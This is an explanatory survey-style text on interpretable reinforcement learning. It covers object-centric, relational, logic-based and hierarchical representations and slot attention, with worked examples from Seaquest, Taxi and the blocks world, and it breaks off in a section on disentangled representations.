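# Structured, symbolic and hierarchical approaches to interpretable learned representations

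## What makes the inputs to a learned decision interpretable?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game, a warehouse or a simulated road. At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose parameters, often millions of them, are adjusted repeatedly during training to increase the reward. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

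A network trained by reinforcement learning can earn a high return even though nobody, including its designers, can tell what in the observation it responded to. The input is the obvious place to start when interpreting an agent's decisions. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that the inputs must be intelligible for anyone to understand the decision-making.

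### Why a policy over pixels is hard to inspect

The usual mathematical model of the loop is the *Markov decision process*. It specifies which states the environment can be in and which actions the agent can take. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it lands in state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and earns the reward $R(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came earlier.) The agent starts out knowing neither $P$ nor $R$, and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected return:

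$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ assigns at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes while the agent follows $\pi$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Under this formula, a state can be any set of numbers that helps the agent collect reward, even if those numbers mean nothing to a person.

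Researchers in this field often use the Atari game *Seaquest*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes its rules. The player steers a submarine, fires torpedoes at enemy submarines and sharks, and picks up divers. Touching anything except a diver destroys the submarine. Oxygen falls at a constant rate, so the submarine has to surface before it runs out, and surfacing with fewer than six divers on board costs one diver. A person understands the screen at a glance, but a standard agent receives the last four frames as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images, a total of 28,224 brightness values, and must choose among 18 joystick actions.

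No single pixel value has a fixed meaning. A pixel that shows part of a shark can show empty water half a second later, so the weight attached to it doesn't encode a rule like "sharks are dangerous". Any information the network has about sharks is in patterns across many pixels and then across unlabeled internal vectors.

*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent, trained with the widely used reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, that keeps attacking enemies while its oxygen runs out. The network may never have learned to detect the oxygen bar, or it may detect the bar but not have learned that surfacing refills it. It may also have learned both, with the points for the next shark still outweighing discounted future rewards. Each problem needs a different fix, and an engineer can't tell which one is present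 by looking at 28,224 brightness values and a table of weights. The score doesn't reveal the cause either. In *Kangaroo*, a game about climbing to the top floor, the paper's PPO agent learned to collect points by punching monkeys, and it averaged a return of 14,592 while reaching the second floor in 0% of runs.

### Readable models and explained models

One broad response is to build the model so that a person can understand its parts. The other is to leave the network as it is and produce an explanation afterwards, such as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected an output. Glanois and colleagues call the first *interpretability*, a passive quality of a model, and the second *explainability*, an activity that someone carries out on a trained model from outside. They take the distinction from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), and it is similar to Lipton's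 (2016) distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton gives the example of people, who often explain their decisions, though nobody takes those explanations as accounts of how the brain works.

A saliency map that highlights a shark does not show whether the agent is trying to flee the shark or shoot it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the advice that saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning should be used as exploratory tools rather than as explanations.

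Lipton complained that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning, and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes it as ill-defined. It also depends on the reader, since what satisfies an engineer may be useless to a legislator. Glanois and colleagues mostly adopt the engineer's point of view. Two of Lipton's narrower notions are the most useful here.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. It is *decomposable* if each part (input, parameter, calculation) has an intuitive meaning. (Lipton has a third notion, algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure and matters less for reading a finished agent.) The two come apart easily. Here is a made-up policy for *Seaquest*, a decision tree with two questions:

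```
if z17 > 0.42:
    if z3 > -1.1: UP
    else:         FIRE
else:             RIGHT
```

Suppose a decision tree tests `z17` and `z3`, two outputs of a neural network that takes the screen as input. Anyone can run the tree by hand in a few seconds without learning anything about the agent. The tree is simulatable over its own inputs, but it fails Lipton's test of decomposability, which disqualifies models with anonymous or highly engineered features. The tree may not even make the decision. Training could push the network to work out the best action and encode it in `z17`, leaving the uninterpretable computation in the network and the tree only reading off the answer. If `z17 > 0.42` were replaced with `oxygen < 0.2`, the tree would be the same size, but a reader would learn something from it.

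*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* counts a model as simulatable only if it is also decomposable, so the first tree would fail both tests. Lipton's looser sense is more useful here because it lets us call the tree simulatable but not decomposable. Glanois and colleagues recommend applying the terms to one component of an agent at a time, and they list a published system that combines an uninterpretable input model with a simulatable decision model.

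A model with readable inputs can still be hard to interpret. A tree 20 questions deep can have over a million leaves, even if any one decision takes only 20 comparisons, and Lipton points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that rules for choosing an agent's individual joystick moves become too numerous to read. Lipton also warns that the weight on a readable input can depend on which other features the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether old age is among the features.

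### One frame of *Seaquest*, four ways

*Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) prints a *Seaquest* scene as readable data, with the player's submarine in a box at [76, 46, 16, 7], oxygen at 0.746 of a full tank, and no divers on board. The four numbers are the box's left edge, top edge, width and height. If we add a diver and one enemy submarine, at positions invented for this example, the same scene can be written in four forms.

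| Form | The frame in that form |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 28,224 brightness values (this frame and the three before it) |
| Object list | player [76, 46, 16, 7]; diver [110, 70, 8, 11]; enemy [20, 46, 8, 11]; oxygen 0.746; divers on board 0 |
| True predicates | `visible_diver`, `left_of(player, diver)`, `above(player, diver)`, `right_of(player, enemy)` |
| Current subtask | `get_diver` |

The second row is an *object-centric representation*. *OCAtari* (2023) describes a software package that produces such lists for many Atari games; for *Seaquest* it returns the player, the divers, the enemies, both sides' missiles, the oxygen bar and the counters. A *predicate*, in the third row, is a named property or relation that is either true or false of objects. *BlendRL* (2024), a framework that mixes logical rules with neural policies, uses `left_of` and `above`. Ye and colleagues use `visible_diver`,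 `oxygen_low` and `full_divers`, the last two of which are false in this frame. Their rules map a visible diver to the subtask `get_diver`, low oxygen to `get_air`, and a full load of divers to `deliver_diver`.

Each step down the table loses information. `left_of(player, diver)` is true whether the diver is two pixels away or sixty, so an agent that received only the third row could not time a torpedo. A still image doesn't show velocity, which is why the pixel agent gets four frames, and an object list needs positions from at least two. Designers therefore often feed different rows to different parts of an agent. In Ye and colleagues' system, the logical rules use the symbols, and the networks that carry out each subtask use the pixels.

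### What each approach takes for granted

Glanois and colleagues sort the work on interpretable inputs into three families. These differ in which rows of the table a person supplies and which the agent has to learn.

In *structured approaches*, the designer supplies a vocabulary of objects and relations and a way to fill it in at every step. The agent learns a policy or a value function (an estimate of the expected return from a state or action) over that vocabulary. In *Seaquest*, it would start from the second or third row and not use the first. This approach gives the most readable agents of the three but also makes the most assumptions. Glanois and colleagues object that people must design the symbols by hand, that many of the methods use operations that gradients cannot pass through, and that the results adapt badly to new tasks or noisy environments.

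The assumption that interpretable inputs are already available has persisted. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) produced policies as short readable programs, tested them only in environments with symbolic inputs, and left perception as a "natural next step". Three years later, *Interpretable Machine Learning* judged relational decision trees to be of limited practical use until someone could extract interpretable relations from the domain. In October 2026, Emunds and colleagues still gave their agents ready-made object data in every experiment so that their results wouldn't depend on any particular object detector. Evidence from such experiments covers the decision but not perception.

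The second family, *learning symbolic representations*, addresses that missing step. The agent starts from the first row and has to reach the second or third. Almost all systems give it some help. Some match the screen against stored pictures of the game's objects, some have a human teacher, and some start from a program that already uses the symbols, so that the network has to learn what would make the program work. Concept bottlenecks, which pass all information through a layer of named concepts, are similar in spirit. Glanois and colleagues consider it a serious open challenge for an agent to find its own abstractions in noisy, high-dimensional input without help.

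*Hierarchical approaches* focus on the last row. A person typically names the subtasks, often with rules or a planning program for choosing among them, and the agent learns how to carry each one out. Such a subtask is called an option, which is a policy with a starting and a stopping condition. In Emunds and colleagues' *Seaquest* agent, readable rules over object data select a skill, and a neural network handles the joystick. A reader can see that the submarine is heading up because oxygen is low, but not why the network made it swerve left on the way. Glanois and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchical approaches in general are interpretable only at the high level, not in their individual actions.

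### What ties a symbol to the screen

All three families run into the *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed under that name in 1990. A symbol such as `oxygen_low` is only a string of characters, so it needs a *grounding*, a mapping that determines when it applies to what the agent observes. If a programmer writes "true when the oxygen bar is less than a fifth full", the grounding is explicit and anyone can dispute the threshold. But when a network learns the mapping, the symbol's name is a guess about what the network learned.

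Such a guess can go wrong in *Seaquest*. Oxygen falls at a constant rate, so a network could compute `oxygen_low` from the length of the oxygen bar or from the number of steps since the last refill. The two methods would almost always agree in the ordinary game, and a log of the agent's decisions would look the same either way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* includes a modified *Seaquest* in which the bar always stays full. In that version, a network that reads the bar would correctly compute that oxygen is not low, while one that counts steps would keep sending the submarine to the surface unnecessarily.

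Glanois and colleagues say that having a person or a program specify the symbols partly bypasses the problem of getting an agent to extract them by itself. They also ask when and how an agent that invents its own symbols should create a new one, and how anyone could judge whether that symbol is good.

### Where the division comes from, and where it blurs

The three families make up the "interpretable inputs" part of the 2021 survey. The other two parts cover interpretable models of the environment and the task, and interpretable decision-making. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024), the version published in the journal *Machine Learning*, keeps the same three parts. Inputs here include any structure available to the agent, such as a breakdown of the task into subtasks, which is why hierarchical approaches belong in this part.

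According to the survey, such inputs are not only readable but can also speed up learning, improve generalisation and transfer to new tasks, and connect easily to reasoning and planning. These benefits are plausible, since a few dozen numbers should be easier to learn from than 28,224, a rule about divers should still hold if the water changes colour, and planning programs need discrete facts. But the survey is a literature review and does not test them. Ye and colleagues, who used symbolic rules to pretrain their agents, reported large gains in *DonkeyKong* but no clear gain in *Seaquest*, which they suggest may be because their rules or subtasks were poor.

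Glanois and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and they list each work once, under its most salient contribution. Other surveys divide the field differently. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) finds no consensus on a taxonomy and proposes his own, which classes hierarchical agents as a kind of interpretable policy, unrelated to inputs. They make up 20 of the 54 works he lists as understandable by design, though by his count only 12 of the 20 focus on interpretability. Hierarchy was introduced to the field to improve performance. He treats relational reinforcement learning, the core of the structured family, as a neighbouring field. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan et al., 2024) groups methods by the pattern they use to build structure into learning.

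Some individual systems also combine families. Emunds and colleagues' agent needs object data from the first family to run its hierarchy from the third. Ye and colleagues' system uses objects, predicates, logical rules and named subtasks, but only in pretraining. The final agent is an ordinary neural network that takes pixels as input and contains no symbols to inspect.

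## How do agents learn when objects and relations are given to them?

The oldest method in this family gives the agent a list of logical facts instead of a screen. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls it *relational reinforcement learning* and credits it to Džeroski and colleagues in 2001. They combined trial-and-error learning with inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules from examples. They tested it on the *blocks world*, a toy planning problem in which the agent stacks and unstacks blocks without knowing beforehand what its moves do.

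### One rule for any number of blocks

Take a tower of three blocks, with `c` on `b` and `b` on `a`. The agent's whole observation is four facts:

```
on(c, b)    on(b, a)    on(a, floor)    clear(c)
```

`clear(c)` means that nothing sits on block `c`, and the agent can move only clear blocks. Suppose its goal is to make `clear(a)` true. It earns a reward of 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for any other move, and the discount factor is 0.9.

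An agent without relations would keep a table with one entry for each combination of arrangement and move. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, but ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091. Nothing the agent learned about uncovering `a` would help it uncover `b`.

The relational learner estimates the same quantity as the table, the *Q-value* of a move. This is the return the agent can expect if it makes that move and plays as well as possible afterwards. The learning runs in a loop:

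1. The agent plays an episode, mostly choosing the move with the highest estimated Q-value and sometimes a random one.
2. The learning program works back through the episode and gives each move a target: its reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate in the next state. Moving `c` to the floor earns 0, but it leads to a state where moving `b` is worth 1, so the target is 0.9.
3. The program fits a decision tree to these examples. The questions in the tree are relational tests, which may contain variables.
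4. The agent plays the next episode with the new tree.

For three blocks, the finished tree could look like this (capital letters are variables):

```
goal: clear(A)      move: X onto Y

on(X, A)?
  yes: 1.0
  no:  on(X, Z) and on(Z, A)?
         yes: 0.9
         no:  0.81
```

The last leaf is for the unhelpful move of putting a loose block on top of the tower. With three blocks, this tree gives the right value for every legal move.

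No test in the tree mentions a particular block, so the first two leaves remain correct with ten blocks or a thousand. The last leaf doesn't. If nine blocks stand on `a`, the best move is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and the tree gives 0.81. The trouble is that a Q-value encodes the distance to the goal, and taller towers bring distances that the agent never met in training. A policy doesn't need to know the distance, so the agent can learn a rule for the move itself:

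```
move(X, floor) :- clear(X), above(X, A)
```

Here `:-` means "if", and `above(X, A)` holds if `X` is on `A` or on something that is above `A`. This rule uncovers any block in any tower. Anyone can check it with toy bricks, so it is simulatable and decomposable. But the simulator supplies all the facts, without errors.

### Walls that behave alike

The rule above describes only what to do. Relational Markov decision processes extend the usual mathematical model to also describe how the world responds. Each state consists of objects that belong to classes, and whatever the agent learns about one member of a class holds for the others. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) proposed a simpler model, the *object-oriented Markov decision process*, which gives up some expressive power to make learning fast.

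In their definition, each class of objects has attributes, and the state is the list of all the objects' attribute values. A relation is a function that returns true or false for a pair of objects. An *effect* is a change to one attribute, such as "add 1 to the taxi's x". A *condition* is the set of relations and attribute values that must hold for an action to have that effect.

Their main test was Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi fetches a passenger from one marked cell and delivers them to another. The classes are Taxi, Passenger, Destination and Wall, and the 5-by-5 grid has 26 wall objects. The designers supplied five relations: `touchN`, `touchS`, `touchE` and `touchW`, which hold when an object is exactly one cell away in that direction, and `on`, which holds when two objects are in the same cell. An ordinary learner has to learn separately for each cell whether it can drive east.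 In the object-oriented version, the agent only has to learn what happens when a wall touches the taxi's east side.

The learning algorithm, DOORMAX, represents the current situation as a string of seven digits. The first four record whether a wall touches the taxi to the north, south, east and west. The last three record whether the taxi is at the passenger's cell, whether it is at the destination, and whether the passenger is on board. If the taxi is in column 2 with walls to the north and west and the passenger on board, the string is `1001001`. When the taxi drives east, its x increases by 1. In column 3 there is still a wall to the north but none to the west, so the string becomes `1000001`. Driving east again increases x by another 1.

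DOORMAX compares the two strings and puts a star where they differ, which gives `100*001`. The star means that a wall to the west makes no difference to driving east. DOORMAX also drops the hypothesis that "East sets x to 3", because the second move set x to 4. Further moves replace more digits with stars, until what remains amounts to "if there is no wall to the east, East adds 1 to x". Where the model can't yet predict an outcome, the algorithm assumes the best possible one, so the agent tries the action and learns what happens.

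Diuk and colleagues prove that this takes few corrections. With $n$ terms in a condition and at most $k$ different effects of an action on an attribute, the algorithm updates its predictions for one type of effect at most $nk + k + 1$ times. For driving east in Taxi, $n$ is 7 and $k$ is 1, so the limit is 9. The proof covers only steps in which something changes, and in the worst case an agent could make exponentially many failed moves first.

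Diuk and colleagues counted the steps each agent took to learn the best route from six test positions, averaged over 100 runs. The comparison agent was Factored-Rmax, which explores in the same optimistic way but describes the state with separate variables instead of objects.

| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4 times |
| Steps, DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.55 times |
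| Steps, Factored-Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 times |

The comparison seems fair to the rival, which received some helpful extra features. DOORMAX's computing time rose from 14 to 294 milliseconds per step on the larger grid, about the same as its rival's 307. Much of DOORMAX's performance also comes from the relations it was given. By supplying `touchE`, the designers had already told the agent that driving east depends on what is next to the taxi, not on its position in the grid. The algorithm also requires that the same action in the same state always have the same result.

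The second test was the first screen of the Atari game *Pitfall*, where a simple program picked out objects by their colours. After 494 actions, the agent had learned enough to cross the screen in 94, the fewest possible. Its model included entries such as "`JumpRight`, when facing right, adds 214 to x" and "`WalkRight` has no effect when a wall touches the man's east side". The agent learns a model of the world rather than a set of rules for acting, and it chooses actions by planning with that model. A jump can therefore be explained by its predicted consequences.

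### Relations without names

A person had to come up with the relation `touchE`, whereas *graph networks* learn relations. They treat objects as the nodes of a graph, apply one learned function to every connected pair, and combine the results for each node. Because every pair shares the same function, whatever the network learns about one pair applies to all of them, much as a variable in a logical rule can stand for any block. *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines* (2018) compares this with an image network that applies the same filter at every location. The graph network's architecture builds in an assumption about relations, as the image network's does about space.

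*Attention* does a similar job. From each entity $i$ the network computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then updates the entity with a weighted average of the values:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of attention that entity $i$ gives to entity $j$. All entities use the same matrices, so the computation works for any number of entities in any order.

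In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) trained an agent of this kind on Box-World, a planning puzzle with coloured keys and locked boxes, and on six mini-games from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The agent achieved the best results at the time on all six mini-games and outperformed human grandmasters on four. So the relational form can help in much harder games than Taxi.

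However, this approach no longer gives us readable rules. If the player's entity attends to a ladder with a weight of 0.8, we know that the ladder's vector had a large share in the update. We don't know whether the relation was "left of", "close to" or one with no name, or how the network used it next. Even calling a vector "the ladder's entity" may be inaccurate. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the entities are feature vectors that an image network computes for parts of the picture, and nothing forces each one to match a single object.

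Zambaldi and colleagues claim interpretability as a benefit. The conference version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Inductive Biases* (2019), reports that the learned internal representations reflected the structure of the problem and the agent's intentions. This evidence is useful, but it came from examining the network after training, which is closer to explainability than to interpretability in the terms that Glanois and colleagues use.

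### Rules that gradients can adjust

*Differentiable logic* lets an agent keep named relations and still learn by gradients, as neural networks do. Gradients measure how the result changes when a parameter changes slightly. An ordinary logical condition is either true or false, so a slight change usually has no effect on it. Differentiable logic instead uses truth values anywhere between 0 and 1 and gives each rule a weight.

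Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, give an example of such a rule from *Kangaroo*:

```
go_right(O1) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, ladder), left_of(O1, O2)
```

It reads: go right if you are the agent, there is a ladder, and you are to the left of it. A *valuation function* computes the soft truth of each condition from the object list. For `left_of` it could be an S-shaped curve over the horizontal gap:

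$$v_{\text{left\_of}}(o_1, o_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_2 - x_1)/10}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the player is at x = 60 and the ladder at x = 80. The gap is 20, so the soft truth is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The two `type` conditions are fully true, so the product of all three is also 0.88. If the rule has a weight of 0.9, its score is 0.79. A second rule, "jump if a monkey is close", has a weight of 0.7 and a condition with a soft truth of 0.30, so it scores 0.21. The scores add up to 1.00, so the logic policy goes right with probability 0.79 and jumps with probability 0.21. Actual systems differ in how they combine and normalise the scores, but the principle is the same.

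Every step in this calculation is smooth, so if going right tends to bring a higher return, training can raise the weight from 0.9 to 0.91 and shift the probability a little. This avoids a problem that Glanois and colleagues find in many structured methods, which contain operations that gradients can't pass through. The drawback is that soft truth values are less clear-cut than strict logic. Three conditions that are each 0.8 true give a product of 0.51, so a long rule can look half false even though each of its conditions more or less holds.

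Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL) brought gradient-based rule learning into reinforcement learning. It starts from a large set of candidate rules and uses the gradient to raise the weights of the useful ones. The number of candidates becomes a problem as predicates are added. There are 120 ways to choose three conditions for a rule from 10 predicates and 4,060 ways from 30, without counting the choice of objects for each condition. NUDGE uses a neural network to guide the search for rules, which makes more complex rule sets practical.

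The third system, BlendRL, deals with a different weakness. Rules are good at "head for the ladder" and poor at dodging a thrown coconut at the right instant. BlendRL therefore trains a logic policy over the object list $z$ and a neural policy over the pixels $x$ together, and mixes their action probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \beta\, \pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid z) + (1 - \beta)\, \pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid x)$$

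The mixing weight $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes from step to step. In the architecture that Shindo and colleagues adopt from BlendRL, a blending module sets $\beta$ using the relations between objects.

Suppose the neural policy in our example goes right with probability 0.20 and jumps with probability 0.80, because a monkey is about to throw something. If $\beta$ is 0.75, the agent goes right with probability 0.75 × 0.79 + 0.25 × 0.20, or about 0.64. If $\beta$ is 0.25, that probability drops to about 0.35 and the agent will probably jump. The highest-scoring rule is "go right, you are left of the ladder" in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the rules alone why the agent acted. The reader also needs to know $\beta$, and when it is low, most of the decision comes from the neural network, which people can't read.

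### Coordinates relative to the player

An agent given a clean list of objects often fails to beat one that sees only pixels. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games, with five random seeds per game. They report human-normalised scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference, averaged over the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate. The pixel agent scored 0.69, while a transformer (a network built on attention) given the exact position and velocity of every object scored 0.54.

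They blame the coordinates. Object lists normally give positions measured from a corner of the screen, so "a cauldron five pixels to my right" is a different input at every place on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response many times over. DOORMAX didn't have this problem, because `touchE` depends only on where the wall is relative to the taxi. Derstroff and colleagues give the network the same advantage without naming any relation. Their method, ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor), picks one object as the *anchor*, usually the player, and rewrites all the others relative to it:

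$$\tilde{o}^{\,i} = \big[\; c^i,\;\; R\,(p^i - p^{\text{anchor}}),\;\; R\,(v^i - v^{\text{anchor}}) \;\big]$$

Here $c^i$ is the type of object $i$, $p^i$ its position and $v^i$ its velocity, which in Atari is the change in position since the previous frame. $R$ is a rotation that aligns the scene with the direction the anchor faces. Atari players have no meaningful heading, so $R$ has no effect there and the method consists of just two subtractions.

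The *Seaquest* frame from the first section shows the effect, although *Seaquest* isn't one of the 13 games. The submarine is at (76, 46) and the diver at (110, 70), so the diver's relative position is (34, 24). If the whole scene moves 20 pixels to the right, both x values change but the relative position stays the same. A policy whose inputs are relative positions must therefore respond in the same way, with no extra training.

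The relative positions preserve the information about other pairs of objects. The enemy submarine at (20, 46) has the relative position (−56, 0), and subtracting that from the diver's gives (90, 24), the gap between diver and enemy. A graph network could work with such gaps directly, but 20 objects form 190 pairs, while ORCA needs only 20 vectors. Derstroff and colleagues didn't test a graph network, so we don't know whether one would play better.

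They tested the change on the transformer, which they call ORBiT when it uses relative coordinates, and on a plain network that takes the object list as one long vector.

| Agent | Absolute coordinates | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network over objects | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer over objects | 0.54 | 1.10 (ORBiT) |

Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the transformer gains more because it can handle each object separately and then combine them. But they say that a few games, including *Asterix*, account for most of its extra gain over the plain network, so we can't safely expect the score to double in an arbitrary game.

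The trained agents then played HackAtari's altered versions of ten of the games. ORBiT lost 4% of its performance and the transformer with absolute coordinates lost 30%. The pixel agent lost only 7%, so most of the gap between ORBiT and the transformer reflects how fragile absolute coordinates are.

### Memory bytes and a chosen anchor

Two things in these experiments came from outside the agent. One is the object list, which comes from OCAtari, a tool that can read objects straight from the game's memory. An Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and in each game certain bytes hold things like the player's horizontal position. Once people have identified those bytes, a program can look up the objects at every frame without analysing the picture. The lookup is fast and exact, so the agent never misses a shark or mistakes one for a diver. Derstroff and colleagues acknowledge that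 they assume a perfect object extractor. A robot couldn't look up the position of a cup this way.

The other is the anchor, which a person chose for each environment. The researchers tested how much this choice matters in Tag, a small arena where the agent chases one target among moving distractors. ORBiT made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor and 20.7 with the target. It made only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with one of the distractors, both fewer than the 1.8 of the same transformer with absolute coordinates. Coordinates measured from a landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so that property can't be enough by itself. The agent benefits when the coordinates describe the relations its decision depends on, which a person had to identify.

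An anchor also has to be present at every step, and the agent is no longer given the anchor's position on the screen. In *Seaquest*, the submarine's depth matters when oxygen runs low. If the submarine were the anchor, the agent would have to work out its depth from an object that never moves, such as the oxygen bar.

ORBiT's input, a list of relative positions, is easy to understand, but how it chooses a joystick action is not, because the list first passes through three transformer layers with 128 numbers for each object. In interpretability, ORBiT is therefore closer to the attention networks than to the rules.

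### What a hand-written vocabulary costs

Glanois and colleagues consider the choice of representation a first delicate question for these methods, and it comes up separately for states, transitions, rewards, values and policies. An agent can't learn a distinction that its vocabulary lacks. For example, the Taxi grid might have an icy cell where driving east moves the taxi two cells instead of one. None of the five relations mentions ice, so the same seven digits lead to two different effects. DOORMAX then rules out "add to x" as the type of effect and deletes everything it had learned about how East adds to x. It had already discarded "set x to", so it has no prediction left and keeps assuming that driving east leads to the best possible outcome. One extra relation, `on(taxi, ice)`, would prevent this, but a person has to see the need for it. Diuk and colleagues had a milder version of this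 problem in *Pitfall*, where they had to add four diagonal `touch` relations before the agent could describe getting on and off a ladder.

A vocabulary also doesn't carry over easily from one game to the next, even when the games use the same words. Shindo and colleagues compare `left_of` in three Atari games. In *Seaquest*, the submarine is left of a diver whenever its x is smaller, whatever the depth. In *Kangaroo*, the player must also be on the same platform as the ladder. In *Skiing*, the comparison is with the midpoint between two flags, which isn't in the list of objects. If a designer copied the *Seaquest* definition into *Kangaroo*, the earlier rule "go right if you are left of a ladder" would send the player walking towards ladders two floors up. NLRL, NUDGE and BlendRL all depend on people to write these definitions for each game. GRAIL tries to learn them from play, starting with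 a general concept of "left" from a language model.

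## Can a network find the objects in an image by itself?

Most of the agents described so far got their objects from a simulator or from the console's memory. To find objects from an image alone, a network has to work out which parts of the image belong together without being told what the objects look like. Researchers call this *object-centric learning*. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most widely used method, *slot attention*.

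### How slots divide up an image

An ordinary image network first turns the picture into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each small region. Slot attention then gathers these into a smaller number of vectors $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the *slots*, each of which should end up describing one object. The slots start as random draws from a single learned distribution. The algorithm then repeats two steps, three times in the original experiments. It first works out how much of each region goes to each slot:

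$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(M_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(M_{il})}$$

Then it updates each slot with the average of what the slot received:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i A_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i A_{ij}}, \qquad s_j \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j, u_j)$$

Here $k$, $q$ and $v$ produce keys, queries and values of length $D$, as in ordinary attention, and the GRU is a small network that controls how much of a slot's old value to keep. The sum in the formula for $A_{ij}$ runs over slots, so each region's shares add up to 1 across the slots. Every region is therefore assigned, and one slot can gain a larger share of a region only if others lose some of theirs. In ordinary attention, the sum runs over the inputs, so every entity could attend to the same ladder and none to the diver.

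Here is an invented example with three regions and two slots. Regions 1 and 2 show parts of a yellow submarine, and region 3 shows a grey shark. Each region's feature is a single number for how yellow it is: 2.0, 1.6 and −1.8. To keep the arithmetic short, $k$, $q$ and $v$ leave the numbers unchanged, and each slot takes the value of its average $u_j$. The slots start at 0.3 and −0.1.

For region 1, the scores are 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 and 2.0 × (−0.1) = −0.2, so slot 1 gets a share of 0.69 and slot 2 gets 0.31. Doing the same for the other regions and repeating gives:

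| Round | Slot 1's share of region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Slot 1 afterwards | Slot 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 1.58 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.79 | −1.73 |

The slots started with slightly different values, and the difference grew until slot 1 had the submarine and slot 2 had the shark. If both slots had started at the same value, each would have taken half of every region in every round, and they would never have separated. If their starting values had been swapped, slot 2 would have ended up with the submarine.

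Training encourages the groups to match objects, although nothing in these steps requires them to. A decoder network turns each slot separately into a full-size picture and a mask, which sets how much that slot contributes at each pixel. The weighted pictures add up to a reconstruction of the original image, and training adjusts all the parameters to reduce the squared error. This favours whole objects because a slot can hold only limited information, and one whole object usually takes less information to describe than parts of several.

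Locatello and colleagues scored the masks with the adjusted Rand index, which compares a grouping of pixels with the true one. A random grouping scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, slot attention scored 98.8%, while an ordinary network in its place scored 60.4%. The trained model also worked on scenes of up to ten objects once the researchers raised the number of slots from 7 to 11.

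The method already showed weaknesses, though. On a dataset of block shapes, one run in five cut the images into stripes, and the researchers left that run out of the average. The method scored 91.3% on flat coloured shapes but only 69.4% on white shapes on black, so colour seems to help a lot when there is no shading. It still scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, which does have shading. The researchers also expected it to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures.

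### What images alone cannot determine

Two years earlier, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) had proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. The proof concerns *disentangled* representations, which have a separate number for each factor that varies in the data, such as an object's position or brightness. It shows that unlabelled data isn't enough to identify such a representation unless the learner also makes assumptions about how the data arose.

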